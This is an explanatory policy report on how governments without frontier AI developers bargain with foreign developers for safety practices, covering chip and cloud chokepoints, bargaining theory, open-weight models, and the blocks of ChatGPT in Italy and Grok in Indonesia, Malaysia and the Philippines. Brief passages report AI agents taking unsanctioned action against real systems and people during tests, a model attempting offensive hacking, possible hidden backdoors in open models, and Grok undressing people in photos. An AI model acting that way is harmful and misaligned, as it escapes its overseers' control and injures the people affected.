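# How governments can obtain safety practices from foreign AI developers that control key inputs

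## Which governments depend on foreign AI developers, and what do they want from them?

Companies in the United States and China build nearly all of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, and people in almost every other country use them. Governments elsewhere want a say in how safe those models are and some assurance that they will keep access to them. But the companies answer first to their home countries' laws, and the chips and data centres that run the models mostly belong to foreign firms too.

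Dealings over safety practices involve three parties. The host government (or host state) is the government of a country where a foreign company sells, invests or operates. The home government is that of the country where the company is based, and its law binds the company first. The third party is the foreign-controlled developer, a firm that builds AI models and whose ownership and final decisions lie outside the host country. Google DeepMind is a foreign-controlled developer from Britain's point of view because it belongs to the American company Alphabet, even though it has its headquarters in London and does much of its research in Britain.

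A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Because the most capable models keep changing, lawmakers have looked for a fixed numerical threshold. California's Senate Bill 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, sets it at 10^26 computing operations used in training. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) uses the same threshold to decide which countries host a frontier developer. Mistral AI in France and Cohere in Canada train their own models, but published estimates put both companies below the threshold. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 uses a broader term, "general-purpose AI model", for any model that can perform a wide range of tasks and that other firms can build into their products.

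In this field, a middle power is an advanced or influential country, other than the United States and China, that hosts no frontier developer. The label depends little on wealth. Schwab and colleagues include Kenya, Nigeria, Brazil and Chile among their twenty jurisdictions because these countries are writing rules for models that foreign companies make.

### How a model reaches users abroad

A trained model is a very large file of numbers, called weights. Someone has to run that file on chips to get answers from it, and a host government's options depend on who runs it and where.

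The simplest route is an app or a website. When a user in Nairobi types a question, the developer's servers, often in another country, run the model and send back an answer. The host government can see that the service exists and can question the company about residents' personal data. It can also order app stores to remove the app and network operators to block the address, though some users will get around a block with software that disguises their location.

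Businesses more often use a programming interface, which lets their own software send requests to the model and show the answers in, for example, a bank's help desk or a hospital's records system. The government has jurisdiction over the bank, so it can set terms for the bank's use of AI and demand its records. It may not know which model a product uses until it asks. Blocking the interface hurts domestic firms as well as the foreign developer, because it breaks the local products that rely on it.

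Large customers, including ministries, often use AI models through a foreign cloud provider, a company that rents out computers in its data centres. The model may then run in a building inside the host country, which the government can inspect or close, and customers' data can stay there. But the model's weights remain secret, and an American cloud provider must still obey American orders about whom it may serve.

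Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, and most of the leading ones that do so are now Chinese. A government can test such a model without asking permission, but neither the developer, the home government nor the host government can recall a copy. The host government also loses sight of who is running the model and for what, and ordering the developer to fix the model does not repair copies already downloaded. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes a case from July 2026 in which this matters. Britain's AI Security Institute and an American government body jointly tested Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive hacking operations. The AI Security Institute is an AI safety institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models.

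None of the four routes lets the host government see what happens before release. A model acquires its abilities in training, and every product that uses it inherits them. Some problems also arise before release. Schwab and colleagues recount that in July 2026 the AI Security Institute and two frontier developers published accounts of AI agents taking unsanctioned action against real systems and people during tests. The institute alone recorded nineteen such events across ten test runs. A country with no institute and no right to the developer's records learns of such events only if someone chooses to publish them.

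### Who controls the inputs

Key inputs are what a country needs to use advanced AI and cannot quickly replace: advanced chips, cloud computing, AI models and the staff who build them. A key input is a chokepoint when one state or a few firms control its supply.

The shares in the table below measure different things. The chip design figure, from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), is Nvidia's share of global AI computing capacity. The manufacturing figures, from TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026), are shares of revenue among foundries, which make chips to other firms' designs. The memory figures, from EconoTimes' *Samsung Narrows SK hynix's HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%* (2026), cover only high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory used beside AI processors. The cloud figures are Synergy Research Group's revenue shares, reported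 in TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026). The rows on equipment and models come from the economist Akimitsu's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

| Input | Who controls it | Home country | How concentrated | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia, followed by Google and Amazon | United States | Nvidia: over 60% of AI computing capacity, end of 2025 | Stanford HAI |
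| Chip manufacture | TSMC | Taiwan | 72.5% of foundry revenue, second quarter of 2026 | TrendForce |
| Chipmaking equipment | ASML | Netherlands | Only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips | Akimitsu |
| Memory | SK hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea (first two), United States | 50%, 33% and 18% of revenue, second quarter of 2026 (rounded) | EconoTimes |
| Cloud | Amazon, Microsoft, Google | United States | 26%, 19% and 16% of revenue, third quarter of 2026 | TelecomTV |
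| Models | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google; Moonshot, Alibaba and DeepSeek | United States; China | 147 of 164 leading models released in 2025 | Akimitsu |

The manufacturing row understates TSMC's position in AI because foundry revenue includes sales of chips for phones and cars. TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI, and Akimitsu puts its share of advanced packaging, the step that joins processor and memory, at about 90%.

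Most of the finished chips then go to the United States. *Geopolitics of AI*, a data collection from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry, estimates that since 2022 about 72% of the world's AI computing power has ended up there and about 10% in China. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the two countries together control nearer 90%. Part of the difference may be that American companies own machines abroad, which a count by location assigns to the host country. Epoch AI also calculates that just five companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024.

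Most frontier developers do not own the chips they use, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners*. A host government that reaches terms with a developer may therefore still need a separate cloud company's cooperation. The separation between developers and cloud companies is becoming less clear, since Anthropic and SpaceX entered the top ten cloud providers for the first time in the third quarter of 2026 (Haranas, 2026, *Cloud Market Share Q3*). Staff are also concentrated, with by far the most AI researchers and developers in the United States. However, Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026) finds that the number of AI scholars moving there has fallen 89% since 2017.

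The market for AI models looks competitive when measured by company but concentrated when measured by country. Akimitsu measures both with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which squares each participant's share of a market, adds the squares and multiplies by 10,000. A single supplier scores 10,000, two equal suppliers score 5,000, and American competition authorities call anything above 1,800 highly concentrated. The makers of leading models score around 490 by company. By country, the score is 5,539 for 2026, although that figure rests on only 23 models released through July. The full-year data for 2025 are more reliable. Of 164 models that year, 79 were Chinese and 68 were American, which gives a score of a little over 4,000. A host government unhappy with one developer can choose among many others, but nearly all of them are subject to the American or Chinese government.

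It is less clear which of the two is ahead. The same Stanford survey, as reported by The Next Web (2026), has a stricter list of notable models, with 50 American and 30 Chinese models for 2025. It also put the best American model only 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one in March 2026. The July test of Kimi K3 found a much wider gap in hacking skills. The Chinese model never achieved the most severe kind of break-in on 41 tasks, while the strongest closed models did so on about twenty, with their safeguards switched off for the test.

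### Dependence as a matter of degree

Woodward and Rogoyski divide the world into producer states, in practice the United States and China, and dependent states, meaning everyone else "to varying degrees". A country may have one input but lack the others. The Netherlands has ASML but no frontier developer. South Korea has the two largest suppliers of high-bandwidth memory, and its science ministry counts eight notable Korean models in 2025. Yet it still buys American processors and cloud services, as do Europe and Japan, according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026). France has Mistral, which increasingly relies on Nvidia for hardware and on Microsoft for money and customers.

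A government also doesn't fully control an input just because its companies make it. American export rules cover some chipmaking equipment made abroad with American technology, so a Dutch or Japanese supplier may need Washington's permission for a sale. Suppliers depend on their buyers too. Nvidia buys about 65% of SK hynix's high-bandwidth memory, according to an estimate by the bank Macquarie in The Korea Times' *Nvidia's weakening AI chip dominance to benefit Samsung* (2026).

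The producer states also depend on foreign inputs. American AI companies need Taiwanese factories, Dutch machines and Korean memory. China makes about 99% of the world's primary gallium, a metal that chipmakers need, but is short of chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's main chip designer, to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Epoch's median estimate is that smuggled chips made up roughly a third of China's total computing power through 2025. Many other countries hold none of the inputs in the table, and in negotiations they can offer only their users and whatever land, electricity or money a company might want.

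### What host governments ask for

The first kind of demand is for safety practices, the steps a developer takes to find and reduce the dangers of its models. These include testing before release, safeguards against misuse, security for the weights, reports of serious incidents and access for outside evaluators. The firmest example is the EU's AI Act, which requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and report serious incidents, wherever the developer is based. Schwab and colleagues studied twenty jurisdictions and found no other that legally requires model developers to evaluate their models. Elsewhere, the safety provisions are mostly in guidance and strategy papers, or apply to the local firms that use a model. Only 22% of all the provisions they mapped are binding law.

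Governments also ask for local research, including laboratories, skilled jobs, training for their people, and models that work well in their languages. Canada can seek this through the Investment Canada Act, which covers foreign purchases in every industry. When a foreign company buys a large Canadian firm, the reviewing minister weighs the effect on technological development in Canada, and buyers often promise to keep research there. Such a promise is called an undertaking. A company gives it to a government or regulator as a condition of approval, and the government can enforce it within stated limits.

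The third demand is for computing power or a guarantee of continued access. Japan's Noetra project, a consortium with money from 44 companies and organisations, is building models for robots and industry. Brookings reports that Noetra's planned computing cluster will use about 27,500 of Nvidia's Rubin processors. Japan therefore depends on an American company to deliver the chips and on the American government to keep allowing it. For models, Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that dependent states negotiate access guarantees, because the US order of June 2026 cut off two of Anthropic's models without warning or any contractual remedy for users.

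Governments could instead try to reduce their dependence by building their own AI capacity. More of them are investing in it, but American companies are spending far more. The European Commission opened a tender in July 2026 for up to seven large AI computing centres and hopes for about €30 billion in public and private money. Five American companies may spend more than $700 billion on equipment and buildings in 2026 alone.

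These demands can conflict. A ministry that wants a data centre may hesitate to back a regulator who wants to delay a model's release. Schwab and colleagues note that for many governments, getting a fair share of AI's benefits is the more pressing concern.

### Why the three parties disagree

A host government has to deal with the harm if a model helps someone attack its hospitals, and with the disruption if hospitals that use the model lose access to it. It has little stake in the developer's profits and would accept somewhat lower profits in exchange for longer testing. The developer wants to sell the same product on the same schedule to customers in many countries. Disclosing test results may expose trade secrets or invite lawsuits, and a concession to one government gives others a reason to ask for the same. Promising to open a research office may be easier for a developer that already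 wanted to hire in that country.

The home government, by contrast, wants to keep its lead over rivals, decide which foreigners may have technology it regards as dangerous, and protect an industry that brings in taxes and influence. It may share the host's interest in safety, as the joint British and American test of Kimi K3 suggests, but still object when a foreign regulator gives orders to its companies. It can also override a company's commercial wishes by refusing an export licence. A company may therefore agree to a host's terms in good faith, and its home government may later forbid it to keep them.

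Three terms from the study of bargaining recur in these disputes. Leverage is the ability to make the other side accept a demand because refusing would be worse for it. An outside option is what a party has left if the two sides don't reach an agreement. For a host government, this might be a downloadable Chinese model, and for a company, the revenue from its other markets. The obsolescing bargain is the pattern in which a host government gains power over a foreign investor once its money is tied up in the country, for example in a data centre that the investor cannot move.

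## What gives a government bargaining power over a foreign company?

A government's bargaining power over a foreign company depends largely on what each side would have if talks failed. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash turned this idea into a rule. In its simplest form, where two sides divide a sum of money and bargain equally well, each side gets what it would have had without a deal, plus half of what the deal adds to their combined total.

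Suppose a developer and a host government have 100 to share if they reach a deal. Without one, the developer can get 60 by selling elsewhere, and the host can get 10 by making do with what it has. Those total 70, so the deal adds 30. Each side takes half of that, which leaves the developer with 75 and the host with 25. Then a second supplier enters the market, and the host could get 30 without the developer. The deal now adds only 10, so each side takes 5, and the developer ends up with 65 and the host with 35. The host has gained 10 without buying anything from the second supplier.

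Nash's rule picks the split with the largest product of the two sides' gains over their outside options, which are what each would get without a deal. If a deal is worth 100 in total and the outside options are worth 10 to the host and 60 to the developer, the two sides divide the remaining 30 equally, because 15 times 15 is 225, while 20 times 10 is only 200. The host ends up with 25. In general, it gets half of (100 + its own outside option − the developer's), so it would get 35 either by raising its own option to 30 or by cutting the developer's to 40. If the two options add up to more than 100, no split can give both sides as much as they would get without a deal.

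The assumption of an equal split is generous to a small country. A developer that offers the same terms everywhere and will not negotiate can keep everything above the host's outside option. The host then gets 10, or 30 once the second supplier arrives, which is less than under Nash's rule in both cases. But its outside option matters even more, because raising it by one point gives the host a full point instead of half.

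Safety practices also differ from money because the two sides value them differently. Giving access to outside testers might be a loss of 2 units to a developer and a gain of 20 to a host that fears attacks on its hospitals. Both gain if the host offers something worth 5 in return, such as a faster permit, and bargaining power only determines how much the host gives. When a demand would hurt the company more than it would help the host, no such trade exists, and the host can get the company to agree only by threatening to make refusal worse for it than agreeing.

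### When a threat works

A government can threaten to block a service, fine the company or shut it out of public contracts. The threat works if the company expects to lose more by refusing than by complying. The expected loss from refusing is the damage the government could do, multiplied by the chance that it will act. The government must also be willing to bear the harm that acting would do to its own country.

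Suppose a hypothetical developer would lose $1 billion in profit if a country blocked its service, and it puts the chance of a block at 20%, for an expected loss of $200 million. The government asks for a safeguard that covers only users in that country and costs $5 million. The developer agrees, and would agree even if it put the chance of a block at 1%. The government then asks it to delay the worldwide release of its next model, which would cost $2 billion. The developer refuses, and would refuse even if it were certain of a block, because losing the country would cost half as much as the delay.

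This is why Schwab and colleagues say that middle powers cannot regulate models where they are developed, but can use their markets to influence how developers deploy them. A developer can filter certain requests in one country alone, but a change in training affects every country because the developer sells the same model everywhere. Testing before release falls between the two. It is a small burden if the host country's institute can test while the developer runs its own checks, and a large one if the developer has to hold the release until the institute is satisfied.

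Even a cheap local demand can become expensive if it sets a precedent. If the developer in the example expects that agreeing to the $5 million safeguard would bring forty more requests of the same size that it could not refuse, agreeing would cost it $205 million. That is more than its expected loss, so it should say no. A host might do better with a request suited to its own circumstances, because other governments would find it harder to copy.

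A government's bargaining power also depends on whether the company believes it will carry out its threats. *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) models a great power that threatens to cut foreign firms off from its goods or services. The paper can assume that the great power will follow through, because it loses nothing by punishing one tiny firm among thousands. By contrast, a host government that blocks one of a handful of AI services also breaks the local products that rely on it. The company has already refused by then, so the block brings no safeguard unless the company changes its mind. Otherwise the government gains only a reputation for carrying out its threats, which may help with the next company.

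The host's loss could grow if the company's home government retaliates. In *Economic Power in International Trade*, Bhattathiripad and Veetil (2026) define power as a country's capacity to harm another more than itself by withdrawing from trade. They simulated a break in trade between every pair of eighty economies and compared each side's loss as a share of its own economic activity. In the median pair, one country's loss was more than four times the other's. The United States was the stronger side against all 79 partners, and China was the stronger side against all but the United States. Canada and Mexico would each lose about a tenth of their economic activity in a break with the United States, which would lose about 1% or less.

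The simulation models a break in all trade, which is far larger than a dispute over one AI service. It also holds prices fixed, so it fits the first months of a break better than the years after it. Still, the figures give most host governments a strong reason to keep a dispute with a developer from becoming a dispute with the US or Chinese government.

### The obsolescing bargain

The economist Raymond Vernon set out the theory of the obsolescing bargain in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971). Before a mining company invests, for example, it can choose among several countries, and a government that wants the mine has to offer low taxes and other favours. Once the company has dug the mine, it cannot move the mine elsewhere. If the mine turns out more profitable than anyone expected, the original terms start to look too generous. Local firms may also have learned enough to run the mine themselves.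 The government can then raise taxes, demand a share of ownership or seize the mine.

Chile's takeover of American-owned copper mines in 1971 is a standard example of a government's power over foreign companies, but even there companies could protect themselves. Eden, Lenway and Schuler recount in *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model* that Kennecott, which had built alliances inside Chile and abroad, won nearly full compensation, while Anaconda, which had no domestic allies, got nothing. Companies can also call on their home government. In the 1980s foreign oil companies defeated Canada's National Energy Program by enlisting the US government, moving their rigs out of the country and cancelling new investment.

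Outside mining and oil, host governments are less likely to gain bargaining power over time. Kobrin (1987), in *Testing the bargaining hypothesis in the manufacturing sector in developing countries*, accepted the earlier evidence on resource extraction and then examined 563 subsidiaries of American manufacturing firms in 49 developing countries. He concluded that relative bargaining power shaped the terms manufacturers got, but that it did not shift steadily towards the host. It could do so where the technology was mature and the factory served mainly the local market. Where technology kept changing and production was spread across countries, companies lost their initial advantage very slowly, and their power could even grow. He also noted that oil companies regained some power when drilling moved into deep water and host governments needed their technology again.

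India is a partial exception. Vachani (1995), in *Enhancing the Obsolescing Bargain Theory*, followed foreign manufacturers there over the fifteen years after India passed restrictive legislation, and found that bargaining power did shift toward the government. American companies kept a smaller share of their original ownership than British and other European ones. According to Eden and colleagues' summary of the study, companies with more advanced technology resisted better over the long run, which fits Kobrin's result. This suggests that a large country with a firm law can improve its terms even in manufacturing, though it took India years.

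These studies mostly measure bargaining success by the share of a subsidiary that the foreign parent kept, because nobody has records of every negotiation. The measure is rough, since a parent that wanted a local partner will look as if it lost. It also doesn't show whether the host government obtained safer products, which it could in principle do without owning any shares.

Mexico's car industry followed the opposite pattern, according to a 1979 study that Eden and colleagues cite. The government was strongest when foreign carmakers were still trying to get in, and the carmakers gained power once they had built ties with local suppliers and dealers. The promise of new technology also kept the government interested in good relations.

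Eden and colleagues responded to such mixed findings with a broader "political bargaining model", in which companies and governments bargain repeatedly, often industry by industry, over many policies besides the terms of entry. The result depends on each side's goals, resources and constraints. A resource is worth what the other side would give up to get it, which depends on the other side's next best alternative. Constraints include trade agreements, home governments and each side's earlier contracts. The obsolescing bargain is a special case in which the company's main resource is something it can no longer move.

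The political bargaining model fits AI better than Vernon's theory does, because a host government may negotiate with the same developer over privacy, public contracts, testing and electricity at once. But the model is much harder to disprove, since almost any outcome fits some combination of goals, resources and constraints, and the paper offers no new test. The model is more useful as a checklist than for predicting who will win.

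An AI developer looks much more like Kobrin's manufacturers than like a copper company. Its product changes every few months, so a government that drives it out loses the next version as well as the current one. The weights and most of the staff usually stay abroad, where the host cannot seize them. Data centres in the host country are the main assets it could seize.

Mexico's experience with foreign carmakers may be the closest match. A host government probably has the most bargaining power while the developer still wants its ministries, banks and hospitals as customers. Once those customers have built the model into their systems, ending the relationship would hurt the host more, and the developer can resist new demands. If so, the host should settle safety terms before its ministries sign contracts. The analogy is imperfect, though, because a bank can switch to another model more easily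 than a carmaker can replace a network of suppliers.

### Control of an input

A developer's home government can also make threats, and Clayton and colleagues' theory is mainly about these. In the theory, a great power controls an input that foreign firms need. It demands something costly, such as money, a change of supplier or a political concession, and threatens to withhold the input from anyone who refuses. The demand can cost the target no more than being cut off would. The great power therefore gains from making its input more attractive or the alternatives worse, while the target gains only from better alternatives.

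How much the target would lose depends on the share of the input that the great power controls, which is written here as w, and on how easily one supplier can replace another, written as s. In the standard model of trade, buyers spread their spending over suppliers that are imperfect substitutes. If they lose suppliers with a share w of that spending, the price of an equally useful bundle rises by a factor of

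(1 − w)^(−1/(s − 1))

Clayton and colleagues use the same expression for foreign suppliers. With s = 3, losing half the supply multiplies the price by 1.4, losing 90% multiplies it by 3.2 and losing 99% multiplies it by 10. The table also includes the values of s from their estimates, 1.78 for financial services and 6 for all other goods and services.

| Share of supply lost (w) | Hard to replace (s = 1.78) | s = 3 | Easy to replace (s = 6) |
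|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.4 times | 1.4 times | 1.1 times |
| 80% | 7.9 times | 2.2 times | 1.4 times |
| 90% | 19 times | 3.2 times | 1.6 times |
| 99% | 366 times | 10 times | 2.5 times |

A government's power rises slowly as its control of an input grows, then steeply as that control becomes nearly complete. A country that wants to be harder to threaten therefore gains the most from its first small alternative source. Clayton and colleagues argue that an alternative provider with a 10% share is enough for a small or medium-sized economy to withstand much of the pressure from a power that controls the rest. Their plain-language essay, *Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World* (2026), gives the example of Russia, which developed its own payment system and connected to Chinese ones after seizing Crimea in 2014. They think this helps explain why the 2022 financial sanctions had a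 somewhat muted effect.

The formula leaves out domestic suppliers, which Clayton and colleagues add in a fuller version. If half of a country's spending on the input goes to domestic suppliers, and s is again 3, losing 90% of the foreign supply multiplies the overall price by about 1.6 instead of 3.2. The fuller version also accounts for how much the country spends on the input, since doubling the price of a minor input does little harm.

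Applying this to AI requires a good deal of guesswork. Clayton and colleagues say the same forces are likely to matter in AI, but they do not estimate s for it, and they call such numbers notoriously hard to pin down even for ordinary goods. They also assume buyers have time to rearrange their purchases. In the first weeks after a cut-off, few buyers can switch, so the damage may be much worse than the table suggests. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) makes the related point that power over a chokepoint depends on stocks, switching costs and the time it takes to build new capacity, as well as on market share.

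The steep part of the curve mostly helps the home government. A host that closes its market takes away some of the developer's customers, and the developer's loss is roughly proportional to their number. The developer can still serve everyone else at the same cost, and if chips are scarce, it can use the freed ones for customers elsewhere. A country with 2% of a developer's sales cannot expect much bargaining power unless it also supplies something that the developer or its home country would struggle to replace.

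Threats of this kind lose force over time, because they push countries to build alternatives. Woodward and Rogoyski compare AI with satellite navigation. The United States stopped degrading the civilian GPS signal in 2000 but could still deny the service in a crisis, and that possibility was enough for Europe to pay for its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance. In Clayton and colleagues' simplest model, each country bans the great power's service and relies on its own, and all of them end up worse off than if no country could coerce the others. The great power can therefore gain by committing to demand less, for example through an international organisation, because other countries will then keep using its service. A host negotiating for guaranteed access can make this argument to the home government, which has its own reasons to want its AI companies to look reliable.

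### Pressing the company or its government

A host government can take its demands to the developer or to the developer's home government. *The Targets of Geoeconomic Coercion* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) studies a similar choice that great powers face. For instance, if the United States wants to stop sales of Dutch chipmaking machines to China, it can pressure ASML or the Dutch government.

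An example with invented numbers illustrates their model. A small country has two industries. The first earns 50 from an American input that it cannot replace. The second earns 10 from the American input and 30 from a rival Chinese technology, which Washington wants it to drop. Threatening to cut off only the second industry would fail, because its firms would rather lose 10 than 30. Threatening the government with a cutoff of both industries would work, because the country would lose 60 from the cutoff but only 30 from dropping the Chinese technology. Washington can therefore use the first industry's dependence to change the second's behaviour, even though it has no complaint about the first. Their term for this is "slack sharing".

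Pressing firms works better when a technology becomes less useful as others abandon it, as with Huawei's telecoms equipment. Each firm counts only its own loss and ignores the harm its decision does to other users. Suppose the Chinese technology would earn the second industry only 8 once most firms had dropped it. The threat of losing 10 is then enough, provided each firm expects the others to give in. A government would count the full loss of 30 and resist harder. In the model, Washington prefers to press firms when this effect is strong, or when it already has a strong hold on the firms whose behaviour it wants to change. It prefers to press the government when the activity it wants to stop harms the United States more.

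A host government that wants safety practices would naturally press the developer directly when the demand is easy to meet and the host's market matters to the company. But some hosts have little that a developer needs and much that its home country needs, such as minerals, military bases or chipmaking equipment. A developer will not delay a release to secure its country's mineral supply, but its government might order it to. Linking AI safety to other issues also exposes the host to retaliation. A home government that dislikes a foreign safety rule can respond with tariffs on cars or wine, and the host's regulator then has to justify the rule to ministers who do not deal with AI.

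For simplicity, the model assumes that the target government does not prepare for pressure in advance and can make its own firms do whatever it agrees to. The second assumption matters for AI because a home government may need to pass a law before it can order a private developer to do what a foreign government wants.

### Downloadable models as an outside option

Models with published weights give a host government a better fallback if it can't reach a deal with a foreign developer, because nobody can recall a copy. They also make the government's threat to block a closed service more believable, because local businesses can switch to these models, which reduces the host's own loss.

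Open-weight models are a weaker outside option the further they trail closed models. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had been four months behind on average since January. The gap was 8 points on its index of general ability, about the distance between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The lag in hacking skills is longer, at six to seven months in October 2026 according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. Britain's AI Security Institute had earlier put it at four to seven months, as reported in Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). A ministry that uses AI to draft letters may hardly notice a four-month lag, but open-weight models are a worse option for an agency defending a power grid against attackers with the newest models.

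In the formula, downloaded models lower w. If American companies supply 95% of the models a country uses and Washington cuts them off, the price of an equally useful bundle rises to 4.5 times its previous level with s = 3. If the country already uses downloaded models for a fifth of its needs, the price rises to 2.2 times. Measuring w is awkward because a free model takes up almost none of a country's spending, however many people use it. Its value as a substitute depends on whether local firms have the chips and engineers to run it when they need it.

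Chips are the harder problem. Akimitsu cites research showing that talk of open models hides how concentrated the computing power behind them is. A host that has downloaded a model but has no chips must rent them, quite possibly from an American cloud company, so w for computing power does not change. A country with some chips in its own data centres is better off because they keep working after a cut-off, but it may be unable to buy more.

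A downloaded copy also leaves the host dependent on the original developer for improvements. China could restrict future models, as Woodward and Rogoyski warn, perhaps after someone used a Chinese model to attack Chinese interests. *Project Greenhouse* (2026) notes that developers who publish a model's weights do not necessarily disclose the training data or the later steps of training. Engineers can retrain a downloaded model to change its behaviour, but passing their tests does not prove that they have removed every unwanted behaviour or hidden backdoor. The outside option therefore loses value over time unless somebody keeps releasing new models or the host learns to train its own.

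Users can also remove the safeguards from a downloaded model. A government can still win better prices or firmer promises of access by threatening to switch to such a model, but the threat is less effective for winning safeguards. A government that switched would have to supply the safeguards itself, and a developer that knows this will take the threat less seriously.

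## What can a government obtain by blocking a service or threatening to?

Four governments have cut off a popular American chatbot and then let it return. Italy did so with ChatGPT in 2023, and Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines did so with Grok in early 2026. Canada made a milder threat in February 2026, when ministers told OpenAI that they would change the law unless it changed its practices. In every case the company offered changes within about three weeks, as one would expect when complying costs much less than losing a market. It is hard to tell how much each government gained, because the companies might have made some of the changes anyway and few outsiders checked them.

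### Italy and ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023 a bug in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. OpenAI confirmed that the bug could also have exposed names, email addresses and the last four digits of payment cards. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, opened an inquiry under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. The Garante also suspected that OpenAI had no legal basis for training on people's personal data and had not properly told them about it, and it objected that ChatGPT gave false information about real people and did not check users' ages.

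On 30 March the Garante ordered OpenAI to temporarily stop processing the data of people in Italy. It addressed the order to the company rather than to network operators, and OpenAI itself withdrew ChatGPT. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that it would "of course defer" to the Italian government, according to The Decoder (2023).

On 3 April, OpenAI asked for a meeting, and two days later its managers spoke to the Garante's commissioners by video. The Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) then set nine conditions and allowed ChatGPT to return if OpenAI met the first seven by 30 April. The table below merges two conditions about the privacy notice, and its last column is based on the Garante's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024).

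| Condition | Deadline (2023) | What OpenAI reported doing |
|---|---|---|
| Explain how it trains on personal data, and show the notice before sign-up | 30 April | Published a notice and linked it from the home, log-in and sign-up pages |
| Let people object to training on data about them, even if they don't use ChatGPT | 30 April | Put a form online for Europeans |
| Let people correct false statements about them, or delete the data | 30 April | Took requests by email or form, and said it was still researching correction |
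| Stop citing its contract with users as the legal basis for training on their data | 30 April | Chose "legitimate interest" as the basis |
| Let users keep their own data out of training | 30 April | Added an opt-out form |
| Ask users their age | 30 April | Refused accounts to under-13s and asked those aged 13 to 17 to confirm a parent's consent |
| Verify users' ages | Plan by 31 May, in use by 30 September | Chose an outside firm, Yoti, on 29 September |
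| Run a media campaign agreed with the Garante | 15 May | Ran newspaper notices and an interview without the Garante's agreement |

OpenAI sent its account of the first seven changes on 28 April, 29 days after the order, and the Garante announced the same day that ChatGPT was back. According to Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy’s Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT*, OpenAI applied many of the changes across Europe. The prospect of the same demands from a much larger market probably explains this better than Italy's own market does. Regulators in Spain, Poland, France and several German states opened inquiries that spring, and the EU's data protection authorities set up a joint task force in April. A form that works for Italians also takes little extra work to offer to the rest of Europe.

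The Garante objected to OpenAI's media campaign within three days because OpenAI had not agreed on the content with it, and in June it judged the revised plans unlikely to reach enough people. In November 2024 it fined OpenAI €15 million for the failed campaign and for breaches going back to ChatGPT's launch, and ordered a new six-month campaign.

OpenAI appealed, and on 18 March 2026 Rome's civil court annulled the entire decision without ruling on whether OpenAI had broken the law (Tribunale di Roma, 2026). Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", a company whose only EU base is in one member state answers mainly to that state's regulator on cross-border matters. OpenAI had set up an Irish subsidiary four days after the bug, and Ireland's Data Protection Commission recognised it as the company's EU base on 15 February 2024. The Garante argued that it could still punish breaches that had ended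 before that date. The judge disagreed because the Garante had not yet taken a final decision when the Irish regulator took over.

The Irish regulator now decides the merits, as the law firm ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026) explains. The analysis lists urgent measures, which the GDPR limits to three months, among the few powers that a national authority keeps after such a change. An authority in the Garante's position could probably still order a sudden stop like the one in 2023, but it could not then impose a fine for practices that affect the whole EU.

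Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) calls the annulled fine the only final GDPR decision that any European authority had taken on the launch of generative AI. It credits the temporary ban with concrete changes to a product that hundreds of millions of people use. On that account, Italy got more from four weeks without ChatGPT than from nineteen months of formal proceedings. However, it got only what OpenAI could do with forms and web pages. OpenAI answered the demand that came closest to the model itself, for a way to correct false statements about people, with an email address and a promise of more research.

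### Grok in Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI and built into his social network X. In late December 2025, users were asking it to undress people in photographs, and it often did. The research group AI Forensics studied 50,000 posts mentioning Grok from the week to 1 January. Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok* (2026) reports that 53% of the images showed people in "minimal attire". Most of those people appeared to be women, and about 2% appeared to be 18 or younger.

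Malaysia's communications regulator sent X and xAI notices on 3 and 8 January asking for preventive action, according to The Vibes (2026). Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January, which Trajano's *Grok* (2026) calls the first direct state intervention against the chatbot. Malaysia followed a day later, and the Philippines soon after. All three governments wanted safeguards that would stop the images in advance, whereas X had largely relied on users to report them. Trajano argues that they could act quickly because they had already blocked sites over pornography and gambling, and so had the laws and procedures ready.

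The terms in the table come from the news agency ANTARA for Indonesia, SoyaCincau (2026) for Malaysia, and Manila Bulletin (2026) and Newsbytes.PH's *DICT lifts ban on Grok after safeguards, compliance commitments* (2026) for the Philippines.

| | Indonesia | Malaysia | Philippines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block | 10 January | 11 January | 16 January |
| Return of access | From 1 February, on conditions | 23 January | 21 January |
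| Days blocked | 22 | 12 | 5 |
| Company's promise | A letter from X with plans for stronger technical safeguards, limits on some features, tighter internal rules and a procedure for incidents | Confirmation at a meeting on 21 January that X had put the required measures in place | A pledge from xAI to disable image-manipulation features that could make deepfakes, and to exclude pornography |
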